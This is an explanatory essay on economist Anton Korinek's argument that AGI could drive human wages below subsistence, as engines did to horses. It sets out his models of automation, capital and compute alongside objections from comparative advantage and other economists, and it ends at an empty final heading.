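# Anton Korinek's argument that human labor could go the way of horses

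## The lump of labor fallacy and the case of the horses

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies how artificial intelligence may affect wages, growth and the distribution of income. He worked on financial crises until 2015, when he turned to AI. According to Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he now heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic has a stake in the question because it sells the kind of system whose effect on wages he studies. His argument predates that job. In Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, he and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz modeled machines that replace workers and push down their pay.

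For generations, economists have told workers who fear that machines will leave them nothing to do that they are committing the lump of labor fallacy. This is the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so that a job done by a machine is lost for good. Korinek agrees that the amount of work isn't fixed, but he doubts that this will keep helping workers after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to perform all tasks that humans can perform. He argues that people might still find work then, but at wages too low to live on. The usual illustration is the horse, which remained useful to the economy through decades of new technology until engines replaced it.

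### How demand for labor sets wages

In a competitive market, the wage follows the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more unit of labor. If a farm has nine workers and a tenth would add $150 worth of grain a day, the farmer gains by hiring at any daily wage below $150. Neighboring farmers would gain too, so they bid the wage up toward $150. The other nine workers earn the same wage because the workers are interchangeable. Anything that changes how much an extra worker adds, such as a better plow, more land, or a machine that does the same job, also changes the wage.

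Suppose a machine takes over some of the work. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) describe an adjustment through prices. Displaced workers compete for other jobs, and wages fall until employers find it profitable to create enough new jobs for the market to clear. Korinek and Stiglitz point to incomes. The machine makes the economy richer, and the extra income supports more jobs. Both accounts explain why it is a fallacy to assume that the number of jobs is fixed. But they differ in what happens to pay, and much of Korinek's argument depends on that difference. The price adjustment restores employment by cutting wages, and only the growth in income raises them again.

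For about two centuries pay did go up. David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, gave the standard explanation in January 2021 at *David Autor, Katya Klinova & Ioana Marinescu on the Work of the Future*, a webinar that Korinek chaired. It was hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. Automation makes people richer, so they buy more. It also gives workers better tools for the tasks that remain, as the nail gun did for roofers and design software did for architects. Economists call such a tool a complement because it raises the value of a worker's labor, whereas a substitute lowers it. New occupations also appear that nobody had thought of. Some serve the new technology, like airplane design, and others, like the sommelier's, exist because customers have more money. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate by Autor and colleagues that 63.5 percent of American employment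 in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940.

Korinek does not dispute any of this, but he explains it by the scarcity of labor. His talk at the San Francisco Fed, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2025), began before the Industrial Revolution, when land was the bottleneck and the marginal worker earned just enough to survive. Industrialization then replaced land with capital as the second main input beside labor. People could build more machines and factories, but they could not produce workers at the same rate, so every round of invention and investment made workers scarcer relative to everything else. By some measures the average worker now earns about 20 times as much as at the start, or a little over 1 percent more each year for 250 years. Labor receives roughly two-thirds of economic output, as he noted on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What impact will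 AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026). If scarcity explains why wages rose, a technology that makes labor as easy to reproduce as capital would remove that cause.

Wages did not rise for everyone, either. Korinek and Juelfs cite research showing that real wages for less-educated Americans have stagnated or fallen in recent decades. They also cite Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's finding that automation caused most of the declines. Most of these workers stayed employed. Part of the workforce has therefore already seen a long fall in pay while output grew and jobs remained available, though their pay stayed far above the level at which they could not feed themselves.

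### Sixty good years for the horse

In 1900, the data would have supported optimism about the future of horses. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), by the MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee, reports that the American population of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railroads replaced the stagecoach. That is about 3 percent a year, faster than the human population grew.

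Each new technology replaced one kind of horse work but increased another, which is the same reason economists give for the continued demand for human labor. A railroad replaced the long-distance coaches that ran beside it, but it also brought more freight and passengers to its stations than ever before, and horses had to haul them the last few miles. Canals had earlier had a similar effect. A horse could tow far more on water than it could pull on a road, so transport got cheaper and people shipped more. Anyone who saw the first steam locomotive and predicted the end of horse labor would have committed what Brynjolfsson and McAfee call a "lump of equine labor fallacy".

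The internal combustion engine later replaced horses, but this took decades. The first gasoline tractors, in the 1900s, were enormous and could plow but not work between rows of growing crops. A general-purpose tractor that could do both went on sale in 1924, and as late as 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960 about three million horses remained in the country, fewer than in 1840. The railroad had replaced horses at one task, but after decades of small improvements the engine replaced them at nearly every task, and the remaining work could not employ twenty million animals.

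Wassily Leontief, another Nobel laureate, compared human workers to horses in 1983. He expected the role of humans as the most important factor of production to shrink, just as the horse's role was "first diminished and then eliminated". Four decades of evidence have so far gone against him. Autor said in 2021 that the United States had been as close to full employment just before the pandemic as in quite a long time. That record deserves some weight, but the horse's sixty-year record was just as reassuring in 1900.

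Brynjolfsson and McAfee think Leontief missed important differences between people and horses. They also reject one of the most popular replies to him, that human wants are infinite and so there will always be work. Demand for transportation grew enormously in the twentieth century, but horses still lost their work. Infinite wants would create endless work, but machines could do it instead of people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more trust in wants that only another human can satisfy, such as the desire for a coach's encouragement, and in the many things machines could not yet do. They expected the limits of machines to protect human work for at least a decade, which has now passed.

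### Where Korinek uses the comparison

Korinek uses the horse comparison only occasionally. At the 2021 webinar, he asked Autor to consider a future in which AI surpasses people in substantially all domains. Employing humans might then be a dominated technology, one that no cost-conscious producer would choose, "just like we don't use horses for transportation anymore". Autor answered that people have automated themselves out of all kinds of work before, from digging ditches by hand to keeping accounts in ledgers, and that new work has kept appearing. He granted that no law keeps automation and new work in balance. He saw no early sign of the horse scenario and expected distribution to be the problem for the next decade or more.

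Korinek and his Virginia colleague Megan Juelfs quote Leontief's sentence twice. In the 2022 working paper, it illustrates technological progress that lowers wages in absolute terms. In slides for a March 2023 webinar, Korinek and Juelfs (2023), *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, it appears beside a more severe condition, the economic redundancy of labor. Labor is redundant in this sense when its market wage is below the subsistence cost, which is what a person must spend to stay alive and able to work, even if work can still be found. The later use fits the history of horses better. A farmer would keep a horse whose work had lost half its value as long as the work still covered feed and stabling, and farmers gave up their horses when it no longer did.

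### From two exceptions to a different question

Korinek has never defended the idea that the amount of work in an economy is fixed, but he has changed his mind about how much workers can be reassured by the fact that this idea is wrong.

In 2017 Korinek and Stiglitz accepted the textbook position but added two exceptions. The first is when wages cannot fall far enough to clear the market. Employers may keep pay above the market level because workers who feel cheated put in less effort, and this leaves some people unemployed. Wages also cannot fall far enough if a worker's marginal product drops below the cost of living, because someone paid the market wage could not eat enough to do the job. The second exception is the transition, when jobs vanish faster than people can find new ones. Their example is the Great Depression, which they say can be viewed as the result of rapid innovation in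 agriculture. Farms needed fewer workers, farm incomes fell, rural customers stopped buying what the cities made, and rural workers could not raise the money to move and retrain. They say the economy recovered only with the government's intervention during the Second World War.

Both exceptions are about unemployment, but by 2022 the question had moved to wages. Korinek and Juelfs again call the lump of labor fallacy false, but say it has no bearing on their concern. They claimed that jobs might not pay a living wage, not that jobs would cease to exist or that no new ones would appear. The 2023 slides list the fallacy among the objections to economic redundancy, along with historical experience and comparative advantage (the principle that a less productive party still gains from trade by doing what it is least bad at). Korinek returned to the subject in June 2024, in a segment of the Future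 of Life Institute's *Anton Korinek on Automating Work and the Economics of an Intelligence Explosion* (2024).

Korinek put the point most bluntly in a lecture published in 2026, where he said that no economic law makes new technology create jobs. In his view, employers will hire people who are willing to work at any wage, but the wage may have to fall a long way first. He sees labor's special place in the economy over the past two hundred years as just a regularity in the data. The 2022 paper had already described the optimistic case as an extrapolation from the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution, which followed a long period of nearly stagnant living standards.

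This is less of a reversal than it looks. The worker in the 2017 paper who cannot live on the market wage is in the same position as the worker in the 2022 paper whose job does not pay enough to live on. The first paper calls this unemployment and the second calls it redundancy. "Redundancy" is the more useful term because it draws attention to wages, which could be too low to live on even when jobs are plentiful.

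### How far people resemble horses

Horses could not retrain or pick up a new tool. If any difference between horses and people protects wages, it should be this one, and the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok builds on it in *What About The Horses?* (2025). He thinks engines and horses were very close to perfect substitutes, meaning that an engine beat a horse by about the same factor at every task, so there was nothing for the horse to specialize in. Food and transport became so cheap that a horse doing the same work as before no longer earned enough to cover its upkeep. He argues that AI's advantage over people is uneven. It might be worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists, and where the ratios differ, people produce more by concentrating on what machines are relatively worse at. New technology then raises their output further, as the tractor did for the farmer but not for the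 horse, which could not drive it.

This is a serious reply, but it has two weaknesses. First, engines were also uneven in what they could do for a generation. The early tractor was good at plowing and useless among growing corn, but that gap closed. Second, Tabarrok's definition of a perfect substitute is stricter than his opponents need. Korinek and Juelfs require only that some additional quantity of machines could replace any given quantity of labor without loss of output. An AI worth a thousand engineers and two economists easily meets that condition. If machines can do every task, they can also drive the tractor, and retraining helps only while there is other work left for people. Tabarrok concedes that people could produce more and still earn less, if the prices of what they make fall faster than their output rises. He also describes a bad case, which he considers possible but unlikely,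 in which fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence take many jobs while adding little to technology or incomes.

The second difference, that breeders set the number of horses, makes matters worse for human wages. When horses' work was no longer profitable, owners bred fewer of them, and the smaller supply kept up the value of those that remained. Nobody adjusts the number of people to the demand for labor. If that demand fell, roughly the same number of workers would be looking for jobs, so the whole adjustment would be in wages, not in population as it was for horses.

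Horses also owned nothing, whereas people own the machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can vote and revolt. These differences mainly affect income from sources other than work. Someone with shares in a robot company can live well even if their labor earns almost nothing, and voters can give themselves a dividend, as Alaskans did with their oil money ($1,884 each in 2014). People with neither shares nor a dividend don't benefit, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite a Credit Suisse estimate that the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014. Ownership and voting can also affect wages. Tabarrok expects the owners of AI to spend their gains on things that people make, which would sustain demand for human labor, and legislatures can restrict certain machines or raise the minimum wage. But a minimum wage does not oblige employers to hire workers who bring in less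 than that wage.

So the horse shows that a long record of rising demand for one kind of labor can end, and that it ends when a general substitute arrives and the work stops covering the cost of upkeep. Whether people will follow depends on conditions that the analogy cannot supply. Korinek's argument states them without horses, and it needs four premises:

1. Machines can do every cognitive and physical task that people do. Earlier machines always left some work that only humans could perform, and displaced workers moved there.
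2. Competition pulls wages toward the machine's cost. No employer will pay a person much more than the price of a machine that does the same job, so that price acts as a ceiling on the wage, and the ceiling comes down as machines get cheaper.
3. Growth in capital and technology does not make up for this. Both have raised the marginal product of labor in the past, and the argument requires that under full automation they no longer raise it enough to offset the competition from machine labor.
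4. The resulting wage is below the subsistence cost. Cheap machines will also lower the price of food and shelter, so wages must fall faster than the cost of staying alive.

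## Work that exists but does not pay a living

Wages can fall a long way before people are unable to live on them, so Korinek and Juelfs separate three concerns about the future of work and state a condition for each. They write the economy's output as F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is labor and m is machinery, which stands for all other inputs. They measure machinery in units that cost one dollar to use. The subsistence cost of one worker is c₀.

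1. Labor-saving progress: new technology reduces the demand for labor at given prices, so the competitive wage falls even though output grows.
2. Perfect substitutability: for any amount of labor, some extra quantity of machines Δm could produce at least as much without it, so that F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m). The cost of those machines does not matter here.
3. Economic redundancy: in the strong form, the replacement machines also cost less than keeping the workers alive, so that Δm < c₀ℓ. The weak form requires only that labor's marginal product, and therefore its wage, is below the subsistence cost, or F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀.

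Strong redundancy implies perfect substitutability, because a machine must be able to do a job to do it cheaply. In a competitive economy it also implies weak redundancy, because no employer gains by paying a worker more than the cost of machines that match the worker's output. If those machines cost $20 a day and living costs $30, the wage is too low to live on.

Neither implication holds in reverse. Korinek and Juelfs show this with an economy in which somebody has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Labor is essential there, so machines are not perfect substitutes. But once every switch has an operator, another worker adds less than the subsistence level c₀, and the wage of all workers falls to what that worker adds. Korinek's first premise, that machines can do everything, is therefore stronger than necessary for his conclusion. Wages can fall below subsistence even if some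 tasks remain for people, as long as there are too few to occupy every worker.

Weak redundancy also depends on how many people want to work. Korinek and Juelfs point out that a more generous welfare system could end it, because some people would stop working and the marginal product of the rest would rise. In their 2023 slides, they add that weak redundancy implies labor-saving progress. That is true if the cost of living, c₀, stays constant, but c₀ can also rise above the wage.

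The time it would take to get from perfect substitutability to strong redundancy depends on how fast machines get cheaper. Suppose it costs $1 billion to replace one unit of labor in its most expensive use, and the subsistence cost is $1,000. If the cost of machines halves every two years, the gap closes in 2 × log₂(1,000,000) years, or about 40. If it halves every four years, the gap takes twice as long to close. Ben Charoenwong of NUS Business School questions this step in his slides, *Discussion of "Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work"*. He argues that Korinek and Juelfs dismiss two centuries of rising wages as extrapolation, but Moore's law, the source of the two-year halving, is also an observation about the past. This is a fair point, but it casts more doubt on the date than on the outcome, because machines could get cheaper at an uneven pace and still end up costing less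 than a worker's upkeep.

### Unemployment and the labor share

Labor can be redundant even at full employment. In an interview with Tim Sablik (2025), *Anton Korinek*, Korinek imagined robots that can do everything people do for a penny a day. Someone who found their job meaningful enough could still do it for a penny a day, in effect as a volunteer, as many retirees already do. Everyone who wanted a job at the going wage could have one, but nobody could live on that wage. In an ordinary recession, by contrast, some people can't find work, while those who keep their jobs earn far more than they need to survive.

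The labor share can also fall without wages falling. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three possible paths for the economy up to 2030. In the most extreme, the labor share drops from 60 to 45.2 percent, but GDP is 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) points out that these changes roughly cancel out. Workers receive 45.2 percent of an economy 1.324 times as large, which equals about 60 percent of GDP without AI, so as a group they earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. Some workers could still lose a great deal, but a shrinking labor share is not evidence that wages are approaching subsistence, because workers could live well on a small share of a very large income.

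### Two forerunners from 2017

Korinek and Stiglitz adapted their example of a worker who cannot live on the market wage from one Stiglitz described in 1976 for developing countries. Suppose a worker adds $6 of value a day but needs $10 worth of food and shelter to stay fit for the job. On a wage of $6 the worker weakens and soon adds even less, while a wage of $10 loses the employer $4 a day. No wage makes it worth hiring this person, so they stay unemployed. If the government supplied the food and shelter, the same person could take the job at $6. Redundant workers can therefore take badly paid work if they have something else to live on, as Korinek's penny-a-day volunteers do, but otherwise they become unemployed.

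Korinek and Stiglitz end the paper with a longer-term scenario, "AI and the Return of Malthus?", which they call somewhat speculative. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until scarce resources hold it at subsistence. Korinek and Stiglitz apply his argument to a world with two populations, humans and AI entities that nobody owns. Each population produces goods and uses up resources to survive and multiply. Humans turn food and housing into more humans about as efficiently as they always have. AI entities turn energy, silicon and aluminum into more AI, and they get better at it quickly because the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

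At first, people as a whole and AI entities both gain from trade, because AI entities mostly need things that people have little use for, such as silicon. Even then, workers without useful skills lose income. As the AI population grows, it competes with people for land and energy. The prices of both rise until ordinary people can't afford them, and the human population declines. This can happen without starvation if many people decide they can't give children the space and education they would want for them, and so have too few to replace the population.

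People start out owning land and other scarce resources, and Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that a law could forbid them to sell these to AI entities, creating a kind of human "reservation". Without such a law, many would be tempted to sell, because AI entities may be more patient and able to pay more. Alternatively, people could receive an income that rises with the price of those resources.

This scenario depends on AI entities keeping what they earn. As long as people own the machines, the earnings go to people, and the risk is instead that rich owners outbid everyone else.

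### Comparative advantage

The strongest objection to the idea that human labor could become redundant is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, even if machines became better than them at everything. Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) makes this argument in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, as does the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith gives the textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals.

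Smith, who reposted the essay in 2026, applies the same logic to computing power. Suppose a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value when an AI works as a doctor for an hour, and $2,000 when it works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one gives up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so the human sees the patient. This works only if something limits the supply of AI without limiting people in the same way. Smith proposes computing power as that limit, because human brains don't use any.

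Tabarrok's historical precedent is that low-skilled workers' incomes rose a lot over the past three centuries, even as population growth, cities and global trade exposed them to competition from millions of people who were better than them at every task. But a month later, in his essay on horses, he wrote that this rise was mostly due to technology and capital rather than comparative advantage. The precedent is also weak because engineers take decades to raise and train, which makes their time expensive, while an AI system can be copied onto new hardware.

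Korinek answered the objection from comparative advantage in August 2022, when Pethokoukis (2022) raised it in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*. He said that comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from an exchange, but not that the terms will be good enough to make a living. His paper with Juelfs explains why the analogy with trade fails. Trade economists take a country's workers as given and look for their best use, usually without considering whether they earn enough to stay alive. Charles Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, adds that there may be fewer jobs than people who want one.

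Suppose a machine is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at cooking. The person is worse at both but has a comparative advantage in cooking, where the gap is smaller, and therefore cooks. If machines also cook, one machine hour produces as many meals as ten hours of human work, so the person earns one-tenth of the price of a machine hour. The wage is $0.50 if a machine hour costs $5 and $50 if it costs $500, even though the person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases. If all the machines are busy coding, the wage may be lower than one-tenth of the machine price but not higher, because at a higher wage it would be profitable to switch a machine to cooking.

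So Tabarrok's title and Korinek's conclusion can both be true. Labor at fifty cents an hour has some value, but nobody can live on it where living costs $30 a day. The real dispute is about how the price of machine time compares with the cost of living.

Smith expects machine time to stay expensive however much of it there is. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and that the extra spending bids up the value of AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost of using it for anything else keeps rising. This cost never reaches zero, but the price of a machine hour depends on the least valuable use that still gets one, and machines spread into less valuable uses as they multiply. If companies can build more machines whenever the price exceeds the cost of building and running them, competition pulls the price back down to that cost, no matter how rich everyone is.

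Smith's argument therefore depends on computing power remaining hard to expand. He cites Rock's law, that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign of bottlenecks unrelated to energy. But computing power became much cheaper even as the factories became more expensive, so these bottlenecks have not kept its price up so far.

Smith doesn't consider the good outcome guaranteed. People and AI both need energy, and if more energy were all it took to make more AI, its owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. In the 2026 repost, he calls this the real economic danger of AI and favors laws that keep data centers from taking too much land and energy. His position is now close to the "reservation" that Korinek and Stiglitz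 proposed in 2017, although he started from the opposite side of the argument.

### Wages against the price of food and energy

If machines make everything cheaper, fifty cents might buy much more than it does today, so the fourth premise compares wages with the cost of subsistence. Korinek and Juelfs think wages are likely to fall faster than that cost if machines keep improving relative to humans at turning energy and raw materials into output. Korinek has since argued that wages will probably fall faster than energy prices, and that food takes a lot of energy to produce.

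Cheaper energy might not help the cook. Suppose a machine hour costs only the electricity it uses, 2 kilowatt-hours. The cook earns a tenth of that an hour, so a ten-hour day pays enough to buy 2 kilowatt-hours. If a day's food and shelter take 20 kilowatt-hours to produce, the cook earns a tenth of what they need. Halving the price of electricity halves both the wage and the cost of living, which leaves the cook as poor as before. A way to produce food and shelter with much less energy would help. AI might discover one, but it might also reduce the energy that a machine hour takes, which would lower the wage again.

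Charoenwong argues that better technology should lower real prices too, and asks Korinek and Juelfs what kind of model would make wages fall faster than prices. Their paper states this condition and gives a reason to expect it, but doesn't contain such a model. It refers instead to models by Korinek and Stiglitz in which wages fall while output grows.

Charoenwong also objects that robot development responds to the labor market. Japan has robots because it is short of people, not because it wants to replace them. By the same logic, falling wages would weaken the incentive to automate further. This could slow automation, but the effect would probably be smaller for general-purpose AI than for factory robots, since a system that companies build to replace highly paid engineers may also be able to replace low-paid clerks.

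Korinek and Juelfs conclude that society should phase out work as machines produce more income and labor loses value, starting with people who are least productive and least satisfied in their jobs. Those people would need income from widely shared ownership of capital or from an unconditional basic income, and anyone who enjoys working could continue. Savings would not last long, since the net worth of the median American family covers only about two years of income. Charoenwong replies that some of these results hold "by power of assumption", because the paper assumes that robots are far more productive than people. In the 2023 slides, Korinek and Juelfs propose introducing a small basic income now and raising it automatically if the labor share declines. The increases could begin well before wages fall, as they would in the extreme scenario for 2030.

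## The conditions under which wages would fall

Korinek and Juelfs refer to models from 2017, in which Korinek and Stiglitz made one change to the textbook economy by adding machine labor. They write output as Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital such as factories and roads, H is human labor, and M is machine labor, meaning the work of AI systems and robots that can stand in for people. Adding H and M makes them perfect substitutes, so a unit of either is worth the same and earns the same wage. Korinek and Stiglitz also assume constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output.

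### Machine labor, capital and land

In this model, whether the wage falls depends on what else grows along with the machines. If capital is fixed, the wage falls because each extra unit of machine labor makes labor more plentiful relative to capital. The extra unit adds to output, but the labor already in use loses exactly as much income as the owners of capital gain.

Suppose output is Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is all labor, human and machine. One unit of capital and one of human labor produce one unit of output, of which workers receive two-thirds and capital owners one-third. Adding seven units of machine labor makes L eight times as large. Output quadruples, but the wage, which is (2/3)(K/L)^(1/3), halves. Capital owners earn four times as much from the same unit of capital.

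If capital also grows eightfold, the ratio K/L and the wage both return to where they started. Output is now eight times as large, so workers' share of it has dropped from 67 percent to about 8 percent, and that share tends to zero as machines multiply. Korinek and Stiglitz think steady wages would not be too bad for workers who care only about their absolute income. The transition could be hard, though. They cite research by Berg and colleagues in which the capital stock takes decades to catch up with a major labor-saving technology. If investors instead build factories before the robots arrive, wages could even rise for a while.

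Wages can fall if a factor of production is scarce. Suppose Y = K^0.3 L^0.6 T^0.1, where T is a fixed supply of land. If capital and labor both grow a thousandfold, output grows about 500-fold and the wage roughly halves, because 1,000^(−0.1) is about one-half. That loss is small relative to the growth, and doubling productivity would undo it. But this wage is measured in goods in general. Land rents rise about 500-fold, so a worker's wage rents only about a thousandth as much land as before. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of housing, where workers might have to live farther and farther from the center of a city even if their wages still bought as much of other goods.

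Better technology could offset the downward pressure on wages. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, multiplies the same production function by a productivity term A, which he expects to grow faster once AI does research. In his lecture published in 2026, Korinek says that technology and capital raise wages while automation lowers them. He thinks many workers may gain in the short term, but that the effect of automation will very likely outweigh the others once machines can do everything.

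### Automation in a race with capital

The 2017 model begins with machines that can already do any job. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model how an economy might reach that point. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do the task. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computing, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a lot. A frontier of automation moves up this ranking exponentially, in line with the growth of computing power. Machines do the tasks below the frontier as well as people do, but only people can do the tasks above it.

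Korinek and Suh also apply this treatment of tasks to the argument that new occupations will keep appearing. They agree that technology creates new jobs, but regard these as new combinations of old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, has to define a goal, draft a text, read the result and decide whether to try again. People did all of these things long before AI. If machines can do each of these tasks, combining them into a new occupation does not protect workers.

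The tasks are also complements, so doing more of one is a poor replacement for doing less of another. This is why wages rise at first. In one of their examples there are ten units of capital for every unit of labor, and the tasks are strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). Their formula gives these values:

| Tasks automated | Capital per automated task | Labor per remaining task | Wage (no automation = 1) |
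|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 87% | 11.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 1 |

When half the tasks are automated, the human tasks hold back the economy because they get 2 units of input each while the automated ones get 20. Automating another task frees its workers to help with the remaining human tasks, and output grows a lot. Nearly all of the gain goes to labor because labor is scarce. But the workers also crowd into fewer tasks. Soon after 80 percent of tasks are automated, this crowding outweighs the gain in output, and the wage drops by about 85 percent. At 91 percent, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, even though people still have to do 9 percent of the tasks. As in the example of the worker who presses the machines' on-switch, wages can collapse before machines can do everything.

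The automated share of tasks at which labor loses its scarcity depends on the ratio of capital to labor, so the figure of 80 percent is not a forecast. The threshold is K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labor. It is 50 percent with one unit of capital per unit of labor, 91 percent with ten and 99 percent with a hundred. Korinek said in the lecture that the simulation uses specific parameter values, and that he showed it to illustrate how a long period of gains for labor could suddenly reverse.

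Since the turning point depends on capital, saving can postpone it, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Suppose first that human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, and that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year. With the parameters of their simulations, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over less than 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow forever at twice the rate of automation. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth because capital can't keep up. Above 18 percent, wages collapse. These limits are generous because the assumed return on capital is very high.

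If human tasks have a maximum complexity, because a brain can do only so much computing, the automation frontier eventually passes it, and no amount of saving can then keep wages up. An economy with enough capital could be paying very high wages for the last human tasks just before that happens, but immediately afterward a worker earns what a machine earns. A long rise in wages is therefore no evidence that the rise will last.

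Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, productivity grows explosively and wages grow with it, even after labor has lost its scarcity. If production needs a fixed factor such as minerals, with a 10 percent share of output, wages eventually fall even if some tasks are always left for people. The fixed factor stops capital from growing, so capital can't keep up with automation. With slow automation of 1 percent a year, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor loses its scarcity after 25. Korinek and Suh think both forces are plausible but leave a model that combines them to future work, so their paper leaves open Korinek's third premise, that growth in capital and technology will fail to make up for competition from machines.

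Korinek also considers a government that slows automation to raise wages. In the model, wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

### AGI in five years or twenty

Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023) presented simulations of this kind to policymakers in a magazine published by the International Monetary Fund. It describes three scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, AI raises productivity and displaced workers move to jobs that are on average more productive. In the two AGI scenarios, AI becomes able to do all human work, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had given the same range of five to 20 years in May 2023. Korinek put the probability of each scenario above 10 percent. Wages rise at first in all three, but in both AGI scenarios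 they plummet as full automation approaches.

The simulations in Korinek's paper with Suh start with 61 percent of tasks already automated and a labor share of 66 percent. Under business as usual, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages nearly keep pace. In the 20-year scenario, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, and in the five-year scenario they collapse after about three years. Output growth then reaches 18 percent a year. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse here too but begin to recover around year nine, when enough capital has built up to make labor scarce again.

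The wage in the model falls from about 1.4 units, the level implied by the starting values, to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. That would be a disaster for most households. But if the average worker earns something like 20 times a bare subsistence income, a third of that wage is still about seven times subsistence. The model supports the claim that wages can fall steeply while output grows rapidly, but it doesn't include a subsistence cost, so the claim that nobody could live on those wages needs a separate argument.

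The 2023 article also lists reasons why the rollout might be slower than the technology allows, including regulation, chip shortages and the time firms need to reorganize. In the five-year scenario, counted from the article's publication, wages would have collapsed around the end of 2026, and they have not. This is evidence against the fastest timetable but little evidence for or against the mechanism. Korinek had already moved the starting point by October 2024, when his slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, put the fast scenario three to five years away.

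### Wages tied to computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, reaches a more hopeful result for wages. He also assumes that machines can do all work, given enough computing power (compute). In his model, each kind of work takes a certain amount of compute to replicate, and compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

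Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In his model AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If people kept some of it to themselves, their part would stay the same size while the machines' part kept expanding, and growth would stall. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, but it means only that people and machines can't divide bottleneck work between them for long. People can keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it doesn't pay better, because firms would automate it if its wage rose above the cost of the compute needed to do it.

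In the long run, people earn at most the value of the compute needed to replicate their work. Suppose replicating a day of someone's work takes 100 units of compute, and each unit produces $1 worth of goods when used elsewhere. The wage is $100 a day. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for every kind of work, replicating the person's day takes only 50 units, but each unit now produces $2 worth of goods, so the wage is still $100. Cheaper machine work doesn't lower wages here because it makes everything workers buy cheaper to the same degree. The cook's wage could fall below subsistence because food needed a fixed amount of energy, but Restrepo's basic model has no such input.

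The labor share still goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, while all computers together can now perform about 10^21 and might one day perform 10^54. With eight billion people, even the lower brain estimate gives a human total about 80,000 times today's computing capacity, so the share could stay high for some time. In the long run it would be negligible. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the labor share can vanish only if capital keeps earning a high return however much of it there is, which fails if production needs land. That is a good reason to doubt that the share reaches zero, but wages can fall even if the share stays positive, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed factor.

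Restrepo also proves that total wages never drop below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce output worth as much as they used to earn. Since a competitive economy already uses its workers in the best way, they must produce at least that much outside the zone, and their wages reflect it.

Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's, though the two seem to conflict. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy without compute. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage is 1 with no automation, climbs to nearly 7 and returns to 1, so it never drops below its starting level either. But today's workers already use many machines, and their wages may include a premium for tasks that machines can't yet do. Workers could still lose that premium under Restrepo's result. He shows that if algorithms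 set the pace of automation, they lose it abruptly when their last task is automated. If a shortage of compute sets the pace, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout.

Restrepo's proof also assumes that workers in the zone need only their own labor. He acknowledges that the proof breaks down if they need land or factories, because they would have to bid against the AI economy for them. He expects the problem to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, which would benefit people who own land.

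### Scarce factors and subsistence

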